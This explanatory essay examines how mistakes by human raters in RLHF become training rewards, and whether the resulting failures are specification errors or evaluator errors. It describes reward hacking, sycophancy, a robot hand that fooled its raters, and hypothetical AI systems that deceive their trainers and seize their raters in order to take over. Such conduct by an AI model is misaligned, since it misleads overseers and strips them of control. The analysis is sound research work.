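# AI failures caused by mistaken human evaluators, and whether they are incentive problems

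## How human approval becomes a training reward, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training then adjusts the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to turn language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers have also applied it to simulated robots and game-playing programs.

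A person may approve a wrong answer because she already believed it, because it persuaded her, or because it was long and confidently worded. If the training process records her approval accurately, the system will produce more such answers, even though every component has worked as its builders intended. The resulting behavior can look the same as when the designer asked for the wrong thing, or when the learned model mispredicted what people would say. Distinguishing these cases requires examining how a judgment becomes a reward.

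### From comparisons to a reward

Many goals are easy to recognize and hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, uses a backflip by a simulated hopping robot as its main example. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The robot learned to do the flip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but they reported that it produced a much less elegant flip.

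*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three stages: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The policy is the AI system being trained, described as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The base policy is the same system before this training starts.

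Researchers mostly collect human feedback by asking people to compare outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the original human-written summary, and paid labelers to pick the better of two. They gathered about 65,000 comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten.

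The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers to people's choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the comparisons. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

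The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model then fits the data perfectly by scoring the wrong answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points above the right one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This handles lapses of attention, which are equally likely to favor either answer, but not mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer, because the fitting procedure can't distinguish those from preferences.

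In the optimization step the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the whole objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

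where $\pi$ is the policy. The expectation is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's, and it equals zero when the two are identical. A larger $\beta$ makes drift cheaper and so pushes the policy harder toward high reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model learned.

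Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This simplifies training, but the judgments still come from human raters, so a rater's mistake still reaches the policy.

### Three rewards

Everyday talk of "the reward" runs together three quantities. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experimental study of whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, keep them apart:

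- $R^*$, true quality, is what the designer wants, such as the correctness of an answer, as careful experts with unlimited time would judge it.
- $R_{\text{human}}$, the human rating, is the judgment that actual raters give with the time, information and biases they have.
- $R_{\text{train}}$, the training reward, is the signal on which the policy trains, usually a model's prediction of the human rating.

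Researchers can only approximate $R^*$, using panels of experts with no time limit or, for programs, large sets of tests. Unlimited time alone does not make ordinary raters as accurate as such experts. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with no time limit.

If all three rewards use the same scale, the total error splits in two:

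$$R_{\text{train}} - R^* = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

The gap between the training reward and the human rating is reward-model error, and the gap between the human rating and true quality is ordinarily evaluator error. The two errors can add up, or they can partly cancel if the reward model marks down something that raters wrongly like.

Specification error has no term of its own in this equation. It occurs when the designer chooses or writes down a target that differs from what she wanted. Sometimes she writes the training reward directly and no raters take part, in which case the whole gap is hers. In other cases she puts the wrong question to the raters. If she asks which of two replies they would rather keep reading, and they answer honestly, their ratings will depart from accuracy although nobody has misjudged anything. The equation gives the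 size of the gap; deciding who made the error also takes knowledge of what the designer asked for. (One could go further and argue that a designer who rewards approval at all has already picked the wrong target. That would turn every evaluator error into a specification error, and it is one of the positions in dispute.)

### A failure at each location

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known specification error, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players. The training reward was the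 game's score, which was recorded correctly, and nobody mistook the agent's behavior for good racing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behavior.

Reward-model error appears when the policy starts producing outputs that the reward model misjudges. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced this error by optimizing policies to increasing degrees against an early version of their reward model and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended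 with a string of abuse and a "pls". Such summaries still gave the rough gist of the post, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, but any rater could easily see that they were bad.

Christiano and colleagues tested versions of their method on Atari games with parts of it removed. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the volleys became extremely long. Human misjudgment could not have caused this, because a program that read the game's real score stood in for the human raters.

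Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its behavior stops matching human preferences. The usual explanation is that the outputs the reward model has to judge change during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that an optimized policy may favor outputs that were rare or absent in the original preference data. Better reward models have not removed the weakness. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched deliberately for flaws and found obvious gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above answers from GPT-5. Similar exploits also arise without a deliberate search. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*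 (2025) describes a training run in which a policy collapsed into bare openers such as "Solution" because the language model serving as judge kept marking them correct. That judge compared answers with a reference solution and was not predicting human ratings, so the case is closely related to reward-model error more than an instance of it.

The standard example of evaluator error is a simulated robot hand from 2017. The task was to grasp an object, and human raters judged the attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Casper and colleagues trace the failure to the two-dimensional images, in which the raters could not tell a hand around the object from a hand in front of it. Because the reward model had learned from the raters' approval, it rewarded the false grasps. OpenAI fixed this problem by adding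 thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could estimate depth.

Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish errors by where the reward comes from. When an automatic check such as a proof checker supplies the reward, they treat a bias toward bad outputs as a specification failure, because a correct checker would have separated good outputs from bad ones. They treat a systematic bias in rewards based on people's preferences as a statistical pattern reflecting those preferences.

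It isn't always clear whether an error came from the labelers or from what they were told. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarization project, labelers rated the model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor. The labelers may have misjudged quality, or the researchers may never have made clear what they meant by it. To address both possibilities, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The human rating is therefore a kind of average over people who disagree about a quarter of the time, even when everyone is careful. High agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that labelers and researchers share.

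### A faulty program under all three rewards

An invented example shows the difference between the two gaps. The task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. True quality is 1 if the program works on every list and 0 otherwise. A rater reads the program for a few minutes, tests it on two or three lists of her own and scores it 1 or 0. The training reward comes from a reward model trained on many past programs and the raters' verdicts on them, and it is 1 when the model predicts approval.

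To find the largest number in a list, program A starts with zero and replaces it whenever it reaches a bigger number. The rater tries [7, 2] and [1, 10, 6], gets 7 and 10, and approves. But on [−5, −2] the program returns 0, when the right answer is −2. Program B has neat comments describing the right method, but its only line of code returns 0 for every list. The reward model predicts approval because programs approved in the past tended to have neat comments, but the rater sees within seconds that the code ignores the list. Program C fixes program A by starting with the first number in the list instead of zero.

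| Program | $R^*$ | $R_{\text{human}}$ | $R_{\text{train}}$ | Location of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails when every number is negative | 0 | 1 | 1 | Evaluator |
| B: tidy comments, no working code | 0 | 0 | 1 | Reward model |
| C: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Training reinforces all three programs equally because all three earn a 1. Programs A and B are both cases of reward hacking, which means scoring higher on the training reward without doing better at what the designer wanted. They need different fixes, because a reward model that always predicted the rater's verdict would give program B a 0 but would still give program A a 1. Program A is an evaluator-limited failure, in which the training reward tracks the human rating but the rating is wrong.

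The two also differ in how likely people are to notice them. Wen and colleagues, who observed faulty programs passing tests that their human evaluators had written, argue that outputs which exploit only the training reward do less harm, because people can recognize and reject them. A developer who spot-checks a few outputs will find program B but may well miss program A, because, like the evaluator, she has only two or three lists in mind.

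### Mistaken, deceived and biased raters

Raters approve wrong answers for different reasons, but their approvals look identical in the preference data. Suppose a user tells an assistant that 15% of 80 is 14, when it is actually 12, and the assistant agrees. Three raters approve the reply. The first had already made the same mistake herself. The second had no view until the reply set out a plausible but false calculation. The third knows the answer is 12 but finds agreement pleasant and correction rude.

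A rater is mistaken if she held a false belief before seeing an output that matches it. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and false memories among the causes of degraded feedback. A reward based on such a rater's approval favors outputs that repeat what she believes, whether or not they would convince anyone else.

The rater who was persuaded by the false calculation was deceived, because the output caused her false belief. The people who watched the robot hand were also deceived, since they had no opinion about whether it held the object until they saw the video. "Deceived" here describes where a belief came from and does not imply that the machine intended anything.

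A rater who knows the right answer can still be biased if she rewards a feature such as length, confidence or agreement more than its connection with quality justifies. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or verbose. A bias toward agreement encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Shapira and colleagues observe that if raters favor replies that affirm the user's stance, the learned reward will favor agreement.

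A reward model can also amplify a bias in the human judgments it learns from. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. Across all edits, people preferred it 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. For edits that shortened the summary, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. The drop among people may reflect a preference for longer summaries or smaller improvements in the shortening edits, but the further drop of about 14 points comes from the reward model.

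The three categories overlap. The rater of program A was deceived, because she formed her false belief from watching it pass her tests. She was also mistaken about something more general, because she already believed that two or three tests were enough. Casper and colleagues sort the same problems by how fully they can be fixed. They think better practice within RLHF could address raters' carelessness and restricted view. They class the difficulty of tasks too hard for people to judge, and the fact that people can be misled, as fundamental problems, meaning that a full solution would need a method other than RLHF.

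### Two senses of "incentive"

Casper and colleagues write that RLHF will actively incentivize misleading behavior when people can be tricked into giving positive feedback. "Incentive" has two meanings in such discussions, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other.

If "incentive" means training pressure, a behavior has an incentive behind it when training makes it more likely because it scores higher, whatever the model wants. The robot hand fits this description. Early in training, the hand moved more or less at random, and some movements put it in front of the object. Raters preferred the resulting clips, the predicted reward for such positions rose, and the policy shifted toward them. None of these steps requires the policy to represent a camera, a rater or a grasp.

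If "incentive" means a motive, the model itself aims at reward or approval, and picks an output because it expects the output to win approval. Such a model might behave differently when it had reason to expect a more discerning rater, or no rater at all. That difference would not be decisive evidence of a motive, because training pressure alone could also produce a habit that appears only when there are signs of a rater. Training pressure might give rise to a motive, but evidence that a behavior scored well during training is not by itself evidence that the model was seeking the score. OpenAI's statement about the robot hand, that such policies "trick the evaluators", suggests a motive, but the account of the training establishes only pressure.

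The robot hand's failure was a problem of both incentives and ignorance: training rewarded the appearance of grasping, and the raters could not see depth. Once the white lines let raters see the gap between hand and object, they stopped approving attempts that only hovered in front of the camera, so hovering no longer earned reward. Because the lines changed both the raters' knowledge and the incentive, their effect doesn't show which mattered more. It is an open question whether the two problems always occur together. There may be failures in which better-informed raters would leave the incentive in place, and others in which a different reward would not help raters who still did not know the answer.

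## The view that the reward was specified wrongly

A designer who trains a system on human approval wants good work but rewards work that people approve of. On one view, this substitution is the error, and nothing later in the process can undo it. Even if her raters are honest and her reward model predicts their verdicts exactly, training will still push the system toward something she did not want.

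Much of the support for this view comes from a comparison with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game recorded the boat's score correctly, but the researchers had wrongly expected a high score to go with finishing the race. A designer who rewards approval likewise expects approval to go with quality. If the reward in CoastRunners was specified wrongly even though the score was accurate, it is hard to see why an accurate record of approval would show that the reward was specified correctly. It seems arbitrary to blame the designer when software does the measuring but the evaluator when a person does.

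Other researchers also classify the problem this way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists rewards that supervisors assign on the basis of false beliefs as a case of "consistent reward misspecification". It also predicts that policies will learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, since that goal earns more reward than telling the truth. This prediction is a claim about motive, and one can accept the classification without it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, treats the difficulty of judging some systems' answers as a problem of task specification.

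### Learning the raters' errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the starkest version of the argument in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists reasons to expect AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. Item 20 starts from the premise that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model has to reproduce such errors to predict the ratings well.

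Suppose raters see pairs of equally correct answers, one confident and one hesitant, and pick the confident one 70% of the time. One candidate reward model scores only correctness, so it predicts an even split. Another adds a bonus for confidence and predicts the 70% rate. After 100 comparisons, 70 of which went to the confident answer, the data are about 3,700 times as probable under the second model. Training therefore selects the second model, even though it includes the raters' bias and so measures quality less well. More data of the same kind would favor it even more strongly.

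Yudkowsky argues that the errors are in the ratings themselves, not in the system's model of them, so a more capable learner will only capture them more fully. A system that maximizes what it has learned will then favor the cases where the errors raise the ratings most. He concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing the rewards that operators assign "kills them".

He doesn't expect anyone to find a better target easily, and he gives his reasons in two neighboring items. In item 18 he argues that no signal reliably shows whether an output is aligned, because some outputs fool or replace the people who produce the signal. In item 19 he adds that nobody knows how to make training direct a system at things in the world rather than at functions of its inputs and rewards. For example, no function of a webcam image guarantees that the world behind the image is safe.

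It is not obvious why biased ratings should be fatal and not merely costly. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about item 20, one participant raises this doubt: a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would seem to lose only a little value. The other replies that an approximation is harmless only if it is roughly right everywhere, and that human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. The examples begin with everyday ones. Waiting in line may take up 95% of a visit to a theme park and only 30% of the memory of it. They end with a powerful system that locks its raters into mechanical suits which keep pressing the thumbs-up button. (The participants set aside a separate problem, which arises when raters judge the system's own outputs as training goes on.)

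The skeptic objects that training would penalize any such behavior, perhaps early enough to instill a simple aversion to harming people. But a system with an accurate model of its own training could behave well in a simulation because the real raters would mark down bad behavior. Once it could reach those raters, the same reasoning would lead it to seize them.

Item 20 describes what follows if a system maximizes ratings, but does not show that training on ratings produces such a system. The participant who defends item 20 grants this, and adds that the story "isn't quite 'reward misspecification'" because training first gets the system to optimize one of its own internal concepts, and that concept later generalizes differently from whatever the ratings stood for. Yudkowsky himself argues in item 16 that training hard on an exact objective does not make a system pursue that objective in new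 situations. Item 20 is therefore a strong argument against maximizing ratings, but a much weaker one about what a system trained on them will do.

Members of DeepMind's alignment team seem to accept the premise more readily than the conclusion. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous comments from eight of them. One mostly agrees with item 20 but calls it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. Another agrees with the literal claim but finds it unclear whether people can build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. Both hope to improve human judgment rather than stop using it, which suggests a different account of what went wrong.

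### Sorting by stage and by source

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise. Problems with human feedback include evaluators who have harmful aims, tasks that are too hard to judge, unrepresentative data, and the limits of comparisons and scores as ways of expressing a judgment. Problems with the reward model include poor generalization from correct labels. Problems with the policy can remain even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations. For example, a policy may learn a goal that coincided with the reward only during training. (A short fourth group covers difficulties that come from training the reward model and the policy together.)

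Casper and colleagues class a deceived rater as a problem of human feedback. They use "misspecification" more narrowly, for the failure of either of two assumptions behind the reward model: that a reward function can represent one person's values, and that a single function can represent a diverse society's. A rater's false belief about a program or a robot hand is neither kind of failure.

The gap between approval and quality nevertheless appears twice in their taxonomy. They discuss it under human feedback, as something that models can exploit, and again under the reward model, where they observe that reward models reflect "human approval instead of human benefit". Both entries are reasonable, because the raters introduce the error and the reward model turns it into a target for optimization. But listing the gap in both places doesn't settle which is to blame, and a defender of the specification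 view can point to the second entry.

Shapira and colleagues classify a bias toward bad outputs by the source of the reward. They call it a specification failure if an automatic check supplies the reward, but attribute it to the raters if the raters' preferences do. They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences and not a failure of reward modeling.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. In the earlier programming example, the rater tested program A only on [7, 2] and [1, 10, 6], so she approved it even though it fails when every number in the list is negative. Suppose the designer automates those two checks and uses the result as the reward. Program A still passes, but its success now counts as a specification failure rather than a result of the rater's judgment. The only difference is that the designer presents the automatic checks as a measure of correctness and the rating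 as a record of somebody's opinion. Proponents of the specification view reject that distinction because the designer wanted a correct program in both cases.

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose also complicates their diagnosis. They place the root cause in the preference data, but they consider it often infeasible to remove human bias there, so they change the reward:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

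This correction applies only to prompts in which the user conveys a false belief. $A$ is 1 if the reply agrees with that belief and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The designer can apply the penalty only if she knows which beliefs are false and can reliably detect agreement with them. Her new reward is better partly because it contains knowledge that the ratings did not supply. So even if changing the reward fixes the problem, that does not by itself show that a bad specification caused it.

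### Outer and inner misalignment

Many researchers know this dispute by other names. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers training that produces a model that itself performs optimization, and distinguishes two problems. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained model pursues.

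Under these definitions, mistaken approval looks like an outer alignment problem. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats it as one when assessing a proposal that relies on human feedback, saying that outer alignment depends partly on the agent's ability to trick the user into thinking it is doing a good job. It concludes that the proposal's outer alignment is very hard to determine because so many factors are involved.

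*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), another survey, warns that classifying failures as outer or inner can be inconsistent in practice. It cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who presented two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In both, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers review each change and merge it if they judge it useful, and the system receives a reward for each merged change. The programmers always judge correctly during training.

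In Shah's first scenario, the deployed system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes. The second scenario has the same training and outcome, but adds that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust while already planning to take over. A majority of the researchers called the first case outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds detail to the first. If that detail makes the failure clearly inner, then the first scenario, which leaves it open, can't be clearly outer.

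Shah considers whether a sharper definition would help. An objective-based definition distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is one between the design and revealed objectives.

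But nobody can tell from the training what the design objective is. If it is how well a change implements the requested feature, with programmers as the judges, then the farms violate it and the failure is inner. If it is the probability that a programmer merges the change, then the farms fully satisfy it and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit every reward that the programmers gave. They differ only over rewards in situations that never came up, such as a programmer under duress, and Shah points out that correcting feedback on inputs outside the training data would not change the resulting system.

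A generalization-based definition avoids those hypothetical situations by looking at the feedback that people actually gave. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalized poorly from it. This is useful in practice because each type of failure suggests a remedy, either fixing the feedback process or broadening the training data. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as bad feedback. If good feedback means rewarding only good outputs, both of Shah's scenarios are inner, since the programmers merged only useful code. If it means rewarding only good outputs that the system chose for good reasons, the second scenario becomes outer, because the programmers rewarded useful code that was part of a deception. The first scenario becomes ambiguous.

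Shah's programmers never make a mistake during training, so his scenarios don't include an evaluator-limited failure. But the same difficulty arises when the rater is deceived. The table takes the rater from the earlier example, who approves program A after her two tests, and applies three standards that Shah mentions and a fourth that requires only reasonable care.

| Standard for good feedback | Her approval of program A | Type of failure |
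|---|---|---|
| It rewards good outputs and never bad ones | Bad feedback | Outer |
| It rewards good outputs only if the system chose them for good reasons | Bad feedback | Outer |
| It catches every flaw that someone could have demonstrated to a checker with limited computing power | Bad feedback, because running the program on [−5, −2] exposes the flaw | Outer |
| It gives the honest judgment of a careful person with the same time and information | Good feedback, if two tests were reasonable in the time she had | Neither |

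The scheme does not cover the case in the last row. The feedback met the standard, so the failure is not outer. But the system did not generalize poorly either, since it still writes the kind of program that earned approval in training. Under the third standard, whether the feedback counts as good also depends on whether a feasible check could expose the program's flaw. If none could, approving the program would count as good feedback even though the program was wrong.

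Someone who calls a deceived rater's approval a specification error has therefore adopted a strict standard, on which feedback must be correct regardless of what the rater could have known. That standard is legitimate, since the designer does want correct programs, but adopting it is a choice about how to use the word "bad", and no further facts about the rater or the system could show that choice to be right or wrong. Shah advises against classifying most failures as outer or inner, although he accepts that some, including CoastRunners, are clear. He prefers more specific questions, such as what information the model has that the oversight process lacks.

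### Whether the label helps anyone repair the system

If every gap between the reward and what the designer wants is a specification error, the label may mean only that something went wrong. In CoastRunners, the designer would need to reward progress around the course. For the robot hand, the raters needed a way to see depth. For program A, the rater needs to test it on a list of negative numbers. If raters know the right answer but prefer flattery, more information would not help, and the designer would have to change the raters' instructions or penalize flattery directly. "Make the reward match what you want" covers all of these repairs but doesn't help her choose between them.

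*Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a harder case for the view. A supervisor wants an agent to reach a safe end state, but she is confused about what certain buttons do. Because of her confusion, any reward function that led the agent to the safe state would look wrong to her, and she would reject it. The paper treats this as a form of reward misspecification, but telling the supervisor to specify a better reward would not help while she still misunderstands the buttons.

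Defenders of the specification view can reply that the label is useful because it rules out some fixes. If the target is wrong, a more accurate reward model will not help, and neither will more ratings from the same people under the same conditions. The designer also has reason to distrust the usual test. Developers commonly evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, and Casper and colleagues point out that this uses human approval for both training and evaluation. A mistake that misleads the raters in training will tend to mislead them again in the test.

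The defenders' best examples are errors that a designer can fix without teaching her raters anything. Casper and colleagues describe one that comes from using comparisons. Imagine that raters always recognize ordinary actions as worth 1. They recognize subtle actions as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook their value in the other 60% and judge them worth 0. In direct comparisons the ordinary action wins 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher. If the designer had asked for scores instead, the subtle actions would have averaged 4 against 1. The raters overlook exactly as much either way, and the designer's choice of question determines whether their oversight reverses the ranking. (Scores bring problems of their own, since people calibrate them poorly and disagree about them more.)

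A defender could go further and argue that the specification includes the whole procedure that turns behavior into reward: the question, the raters, their time limit and what they can see. The designer chose all of these, and the raters only answered her question. On this reading, OpenAI changed the specification of the grasping task when it added the white lines.

This last reply saves the view but weakens it considerably. If the specification includes everything the raters know and can see, then informing them improves the specification by definition, and the view is no longer an alternative to the claim that they lacked knowledge. The reply about ruled-out repairs is sound, but "evaluator error" rules out the same repairs. The specification view adds something when the designer could have asked a better question, as in the example of the subtle actions, or when she wants accuracy but asks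 people which reply they would rather keep reading.

This view helps much less with program A. The designer already wanted a correct program and asked her rater to look for one. She can't simply reward correctness, because someone or something first has to find out whether the program is correct, and her rater didn't think to try a list of negative numbers.

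## The view that the evaluator lacked knowledge

The rater who approved program A tested it in good faith and reported her conclusion honestly. On a second view, such failures are due to the rater's ignorance, and the reward is only one of the ways her ignorance reaches the AI system. Someone who believes a falsehood will pass it on to the system whether she rates its answers, labels its data or writes examples for it to copy.

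Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of feedback that makes this view precise. They describe a system's behavior by its features, such as whether a robot hand grasped an object. In simplified notation, let $f_i$ be the extent to which feature $i$ is really present, $b_i$ the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present, and $v_i$ how much she values it. If she wants what the designer wants, then

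$$R^* = \sum_i f_i v_i, \qquad R_{\text{human}} = \sum_i b_i v_i, \qquad R_{\text{human}} - R^* = \sum_i (b_i - f_i)\,v_i$$

The rating and the true quality are sums that use the same values, so they can differ only if the rater has a false belief. When the simulated hand hovered in front of the camera, the feature "grasped the object" had $f = 0$ and $b = 1$. If grasping is worth 1, the rating was 1 and the true quality was 0. The approval still correctly showed that the rater valued grasping. Lang and Forré suggest interpreting her approval as approval of what she believed she saw, although they concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

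They give three reasons why an evaluator may be unable to judge behavior correctly. She may see only part of it, as the raters of the robot hand did. She may see all of it but lack the competence to assess it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Or she may be unable to quantify her own values. In the first two cases she does not know what the system did, but the third problem would remain even if she knew everything about its behavior.

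### Errors that need no approval

Suppose the designer stops using ratings and instead asks the same rater to write programs for the policy to copy. The rater might well write program A, since starting from zero looks right to her and works on the lists she thinks to try. The policy then learns to write the same faulty program, although nobody rewarded it for looking correct.

Language models learn from people in this way before any RLHF, by predicting text from the web. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models pick up popular misconceptions from that text. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health to law, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood,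 a false answer that is highly probable given the model's training text. They contrast it with errors of plain incompetence, such as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 (it is 152,643), which did not come from copying a common belief.

Because a larger model is a better learner, it should get more multiplications right but also reproduce misconceptions more faithfully. When Lin and colleagues tested models of different sizes, the larger ones generally gave fewer truthful answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror," while the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model the researchers tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person who had access to the internet and about two minutes per question.

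Part of that gap comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded some that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which makes the test unusually hard for GPT-3. But larger models were also less truthful in another family, which wasn't used to select the questions. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. The wording of the questions is therefore unlikely to have caused the trend, though this result doesn't rule out every other weakness.

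Copying preserves an error at roughly the rate at which people make it. If 70% of the people who write about a question repeat the myth, a model that gives the myth probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The way developers generate answers can then make matters worse. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable next word, so a myth that most writers repeat could come out every time.

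These scores are out of date. Models released soon after the benchmark did better, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, but the best still scored well below humans. Human feedback can presumably correct inherited falsehoods when the people giving it know more than the people who wrote the text. Later scores are harder to interpret. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that fixed benchmarks of this kind assume that models have not already seen the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses a separate flaw, in which superficial features of the answers reveal which ones are true. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a current model has stopped inheriting misconceptions.

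The argument from imitation shows that evaluator errors can survive without any reward for approval, but not that they involve no incentive at all. Nobody seems to have defended the stronger claim in print. Lin and colleagues, whose evidence supports it best, say the opposite when they define imitative falsehoods as cases where the training objective "actually incentivizes a false answer". They are right if "incentive" means training pressure, because repeating the myth lowers the model's loss. But this is pressure to match what people wrote, whether or not it convinces anyone.

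### Which mistakes survive

Ignorance does lasting damage when it follows a pattern, because more labels average out random errors but only confirm shared ones.

*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that improve themselves while in use, measures part of this difference by comparing the labels' error rate on questions the model gets wrong with their error rate on questions it gets right. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and two labelers each mislabel 10 of the 100. The first spreads her errors evenly, so her error rate is 10% in both groups. The second makes all 10 of her errors on questions the model also gets wrong, so her error rates are 50% and 0%. Both labelers are 90% accurate, but training on the second labeler's answers would reinforce half of the model's mistakes, compared with a tenth for the first. If a model learned its misconceptions from people,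 its labelers are likely to resemble the second.

Shared errors are also hard to notice. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes experiments that added the same artificial labeling errors to a model's training data and to the data used to check it. The models appeared to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong. The errors went undetected even though these were ordinary supervised models, whose outputs didn't need anyone's approval.

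### When the model knows more than its evaluator

A model that repeats a myth may lack the correct information, as the people it copied did. GPT-3 became more truthful when its prompt encouraged truthfulness, but the share of answers that were both true and informative didn't noticeably rise. The gain came largely from noncommittal replies, so it is weak evidence that the model had the correct information all along.

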